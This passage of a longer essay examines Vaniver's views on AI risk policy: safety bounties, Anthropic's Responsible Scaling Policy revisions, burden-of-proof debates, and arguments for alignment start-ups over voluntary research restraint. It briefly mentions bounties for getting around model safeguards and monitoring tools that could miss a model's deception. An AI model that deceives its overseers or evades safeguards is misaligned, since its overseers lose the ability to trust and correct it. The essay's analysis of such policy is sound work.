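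The evidence on paying people to report flaws is mixed. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* found that traditional programmes attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, but that the closest equivalent for AI had produced fewer useful examples than other kinds of testing. Anthropic has since offered up to $35,000 for new ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Yet in 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* still described a field with little habit of reporting flaws, few channels for doing so and no legal protection for outside testers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Their title suggests a difference from ordinary software, whose makers can usually repair a flaw without removing the feature.

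On 26 July 2023 Vaniver posted another set of security proposals, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*. Anthropic recommended that nobody have standing access to its most sensitive systems. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also wanted developers to keep records linking each released model to the company that made it, and governments to require these practices in their contracts. Vaniver was glad that Anthropic took security seriously but regretted that it said so little about cooperation between companies and governments, the part he had thought about most.

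### The burden of proof

Soares wrote in his review that the situation would be far less dire if developers promised not to scale up unless they really needed to. Instead, he wrote, they scaled up by default, and only the most conscientious gave even vague conditions for stopping. Vaniver strongly agreed in the comments. He had been saying for a while that the big change needed was to shift the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show a model was safe, and he was somewhat hopeful that new regulation would do this.

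Another commenter argued that policies like Anthropic's could lock in the opposite rule. If governments copied them, a company might be free to continue until auditors proved its model was dangerous, which is not how other high-risk industries work. The commenter also thought Anthropic's conditions were too easy to meet, because the company could complete its security checklist, publish a definition of ASL-4 and carry on.

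Vaniver answered that an RSP is a conditional pause by design. A company that has its protections ready early never needs to pause, so the policy rewards preparation. He called the ASL-4 section an IOU and predicted that once Anthropic published it, people would argue over whether the company had got it right. Ideally, he said, an independent body would write the standards by then.

He agreed that putting the burden on those who want to scale was safer and probably appropriate, but he worried that developers might have to scale up to get the evidence they would need for permission to do so. If researchers can learn how a larger model behaves only by training it, a rule that demands proof first amounts to a ban. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* similarly concluded that requiring good safety arguments based on a model's inner workings would come close to a ban in practice, because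 such arguments were quite unlikely within five years.

Medicine avoids this circle by working in stages. A drug company must test a small dose on a few people before it may test a larger one on many. Developers could likewise use each model as evidence about a slightly larger one, but Vaniver's warning about early success limits how much that evidence can show. Someone who favours an indefinite halt need not see the circle as a problem. Vaniver supported shifting the burden for now, but he worried that doing the right thing for the wrong reasons could lead to mistakes later, and he wanted a better way to evaluate risk.

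### What became of the policy

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy with a more flexible one. The update set new thresholds for dangerous abilities. It also borrowed from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and this moved the policy slightly towards the burden of proof Vaniver preferred. Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

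The first real test of the levels came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk that the model would help people make weapons such as biological ones. This supports Vaniver's criticism of the tests, because the testers had found no proof of danger but could not rule it out. Anthropic also chose to apply the protections when in doubt, as he had recommended. However, it announced them only at release, and he had wanted a laboratory to have ASL-3 security before it found out which kind of model it had.

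The predicted argument about ASL-4 also happened. A critic said Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, called this false. He said the policy clearly specified ASL-4 thresholds for weapons and for AI research, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before release.

Version 3.0, released in February 2026, did more damage to what Vaniver had praised. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company had already released one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and he welcomed the new risk reports and the move towards outside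 review. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other companies did not. Vaniver had shared that impression, and in 2023 he had defended describing the commitments as concrete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists three more versions by May 2026 in *Published company policies*, and a fourth, 3.4, as the current one.

Vaniver had warned that the approach might succeed at ASL-3 and fail afterwards. Anthropic did give up the promise after its first ASL-3 release, but it said this was because competitors had made no similar commitments. In his review, Vaniver had concentrated on whether tests would find the danger in time and written little about whether a company would stay willing to stop. A commenter who had worked in level 3 biosafety laboratories came closer to that problem. They thought the comparison with biosafety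 was good, but objected that the commitments were voluntary and could let policymakers appear to have acted when they had done nothing.

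## His case for alignment companies over voluntary restraint

On 31 May 2024 Vaniver and his coauthors called for more companies focused on alignment in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. His coauthors included Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research. They argued against voluntary restraint, in which safety-minded people choose not to do or publish work because it might also make AI systems more capable.

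Both men had a financial interest in the subject. AE Studio wanted to move its consulting towards alignment, and the post invited readers to work for the company and wealthy investors to ask about deals. Vaniver disclosed investments in OpenAI and other AI start-ups, and wrote that he would happily burn them all to still be alive in a few decades.

### What companies might add

The authors thought that investors would put up money that donors would not, and that successful companies would produce wealthy employees who could fund others. They had seen people in the field raise too little money too late and then lose working time to fundraising. They expected many billions of dollars to go into alignment research over the next decade, and wanted investors to practise on smaller sums first. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, however, Ngo compared alignment with renewable energy and thought alignment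 research was much harder to accelerate, partly because progress is harder to measure and funding is less of a bottleneck.

Companies also get feedback, and a lack of feedback had kept Vaniver out of AI safety for years. The authors advised anyone who couldn't tell whether they were making progress on alignment as a whole to pick a smaller problem and see what customers thought of the solution. For example, a firm that sells a tool for catching models' mistakes might learn within months whether anyone finds it useful.

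They admitted that this ties a founder to society's perception of reality rather than to reality. Vaniver had found a similar weakness in Christiano's plan, where the system would judge its own methods. Customers will drop a tool that misses mistakes they can see, but may keep paying for one that would miss a model's deception.

The authors took seriously the related worry that products built for today's models would fail on stronger ones. They thought that people could probably detect such failures, that the failures would be more convincing than theory, and that repeated improvement might save some of the ideas. They conceded that detection would be harder if AI advanced very suddenly. This concession matters a good deal because MIRI's case for a halt rests on failures that nobody can correct afterwards.

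The authors wanted many teams to pursue conflicting ideas because nobody had a clear plan for alignment. If there were a clear plan, they wrote, one central engineering project might be enough. They also hoped start-ups would attempt expensive long shots such as whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). They were unsure whether investors would spread their money this widely or all back the same fashionable ideas.

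They thought the field's critics had made the shortage of ideas worse. Many commentators had tried to show how hard alignment is by concentrating on why proposals would fail, and people had put less effort into improving them. Criticism helps when an idea can't be fixed, because its supporters can move to a better one. But the field had no clear agenda to move them to, so the authors preferred to build on half-formed ideas while keeping very high standards. Vaniver's best-known technical post is a long account of how a proposal might fail, although it also identifies what the proposal would need to work.

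### Would they speed up AI?

A new alignment company could discover better training methods, increase demand for AI, or gradually turn into an ordinary AI developer. The authors answered that "the horse has fled the barn." Capabilities researchers outnumbered alignment researchers by orders of magnitude, so they thought safety start-ups would add very little to capabilities. Such companies might even draw money and talent away from firms that ignored alignment.

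They supported this with a survey in which about 70 percent of the alignment researchers who answered disagreed, somewhat or strongly, that people should not do alignment research with "some probability" of also advancing capabilities. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that about 125 researchers took part. Nearly all of them came through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, and AE Studio donated $40 for each respondent with a current alignment grant. Only about 40 percent had been in the field for two years or more.

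People who answer a forum post may not represent the whole field. AE Studio recruited a separate group of effective altruists in the same way, and a commenter under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* said one of its findings was overstated compared with larger samples.

The wording is a bigger problem, because someone can reject a ban on all research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities and still want researchers to withhold dangerous findings. Soares, a prominent advocate of restraint, has said he does not consider all such research bad, so he might well have answered with the majority. More than 60 percent of the researchers also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

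*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, challenges the claim that alignment work has little effect on capabilities. It describes how alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI found that its raters preferred a model trained this way to one over 100 times larger that had only learned from examples of good answers. ChatGPT built on this work, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano, who worked on the method, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good dialogues.

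If the essay is right, counting researchers is a poor way to estimate their influence, because a few people can make an important discovery. ChatGPT came out before the start-ups post, so the episode does not refute a claim about what more alignment companies would do in 2024. But the essay predicts that the same thing will happen again with methods for grading work that people cannot easily check, and with efforts to automate alignment research.

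The record is less clear for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. One commenter under *A rocket interpretability analogy* did not think anyone had used it to make a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened otherwise, but another was willing to bet that someone had.

### Vaniver's estimate

In a separate comment on the joint post, Vaniver estimated that holding back delays capabilities by 5 percent at the very most and probably cuts the pace of safety work in half, which he thought was a bad trade. The post itself gave no such numbers. He wrote that his coauthors broadly agreed with the post's points, but that he wanted to make bolder claims.

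Suppose a dangerous capability is ten years away and safety researchers complete 100 useful projects a year. Without restraint, they finish 1,000 before it arrives. On these figures, restraint slows capabilities to 95 percent of their former speed, which gives the researchers about 10.5 years, but they complete only 50 projects a year. They finish about 526, or 53 percent as many (0.5/0.95). To finish 1,000 at that rate, they would need 20 years, so restraint would have to halve the speed of capabilities too.

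Vaniver did not derive either figure. He said such effects are hard to estimate and that the numbers seemed to have been different in the past. He also thought restraint would matter substantially less if one only counted the people involved. He had assumed that those who care most about safety tend to work on the most transformative ideas, and so lose more by holding back.

One researcher's experience supports his view of the drawbacks of voluntary restraint. Their post, *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, urged caution about publishing, but they later endorsed it less strongly. They had been too new to the field to judge which findings were dangerous, and believed that trying to avoid even the most indirect help to capabilities had held back their own work. They still thought people should not publish research that blatantly advances capabilities.

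The simple calculation assumes that researchers work at a constant rate and that restraint affects all their work equally. But some safety work will only become possible with later models. Suppose this is 90 percent of the useful work and restraint today does not slow it. Restraint then halves the remaining 10 percent, which leaves 95 percent, and the extra time exactly makes up the loss. If more than 90 percent of the work depends on later models, restraint leads to more useful work in total.

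Vaniver's figures also leave out the effect of restraint on other people. Researchers who hold back may encourage colleagues to do the same, and may be more credible when they ask governments to regulate AI companies. *What just happened?* recommends that people choose as though they were deciding for many others, partly because others may copy them. Vaniver's estimate is also an argument about small differences at the margin. *What just happened?* distrusts such arguments, comparing them to an investor's belief that he can sell just before a bubble bursts.

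### Work that takes time

Soares gives a reason to value even a short delay. He rejects the defence that a project advances alignment more than capabilities, and thinks such research usually does more harm than good. In his simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these among themselves and work in parallel. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years, no matter how many people join. If advanced AI is 26 years away, speeding it up by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year work, even if the speedup lets researchers finish everything else.

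Vaniver's 5 percent would be enough to cause this failure. If AI would arrive in 26 years with restraint, it would arrive in about 24.7 years without it, just before the 25-year projects are finished. But if restraint also halves the pace of those projects, they take 50 years and still finish too late. Soares's argument therefore works only if restraint does little to slow the longest projects. He has some reason to expect this, because he thinks the slowest work is theoretical and the people doing it are less likely to publish large advances in capabilities.

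His advice on publishing depends on the field. In the 2023 post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. He expected researchers to need privacy before the field succeeded, and suggested that they share results within a network committed to not advancing capabilities.

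A commenter there thought this underestimated the harm of secrecy, because software tools improve when thousands of people use them and report problems. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. That is a speed-up of about 10 percent, and Vaniver thought restraint could prevent at most half that.

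### Choosing to stop and making others stop

Vaniver's estimate applies only to voluntary restraint, not to a government-enforced halt. His joint post favoured "strong government oversight and regulation" because the field had grown too large for a few laboratories to prevent catastrophe by agreement. The authors hoped that safety companies would build the tools regulators needed, and that investors worried about extinction would make the industry less likely to fight regulation.

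They also thought a pause needs an exit condition and active work towards meeting it. Otherwise it would be only a temporary reprieve or the start of stagnation. They wanted people to start the necessary projects before any pause began. Vaniver had once made a similar point about donors who plan to give later. He wrote that unless they can say what would end the wait, their strategy is never to give.

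Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, made a detailed case for restraint in 2026. He distinguishes a single developer slowing down from many doing so together. Restraint by a single developer is easier to arrange, but rivals can carry on and create the same danger, so he focuses on collective restraint, especially between countries.

One of his examples shows why rival countries might both agree to wait. A country believes there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance if its rival does, but only a 10 percent chance if neither rushes. If the rival races, the country has a strong reason to race too. If the rival waits, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so waiting may be better even if no outside body enforces it.

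Carlsmith also considers the downside of delay. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a further 0.1 percent annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he thinks waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which danger one counts. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for at least a few years.

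He is much less confident that countries will agree, and worries that enforcing a halt could concentrate power. He opposes giving up technical safety work to campaign for restraint, and wants clear standards for letting development resume. Vaniver and his coauthors hold similar views on those points.

### Investors, buyers and secrecy

The start-ups post drew several objections from people with business experience. One commenter had seen companies fail because the founders' aims conflicted with their duties to investors, and recommended founding start-ups as public benefit corporations, whose directors must legally consider a stated purpose alongside profit. Rosenblatt agreed that companies should be structured to protect their mission. He accepted that most start-ups fail, but thought the biggest opportunities are often the least likely to succeed.

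The commenter replied that an investor can spread such risks over many companies, while a founder has everything in one. Rosenblatt suggested a trust that would give safety start-ups a small share in one another's success. This would reduce a founder's losses if their company failed, but investors could still push the company to favour marketable products over important research.

Another commenter, who worked at an AI start-up, thought the most likely way for alignment companies to make money was to sell themselves to a large AI developer. If advanced AI was three to five years away, big developers might soon be desperate for alignment expertise. A company hoping for such a sale has a reason not to publish everything it discovers. That weakens Vaniver's case, because other researchers can't use unpublished findings, whether they are withheld to raise a company's price or out of caution.

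The large developers may already be doing this. In May 2026 Daniel Tan guessed that they have an "internal warehouse" of alignment results they can never publish because the work is too close to their trade secrets.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offers some support for the argument about capital. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. That August the two companies organised a research meeting, which was the occasion for *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Goodfire's funding and access to a leading developer are not evidence that it had made advanced AI safer.

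Anthropic is a much larger test of what happens to a company with safety aims. *What just happened?* argues that the company blurred the line between alignment and capabilities from the start. For its first paper, Anthropic built an early predecessor of Claude to have a capable assistant to align. *What just happened?* praises the company's early interpretability research as scientifically valuable, but describes it as small compared with the work that also made models more capable.
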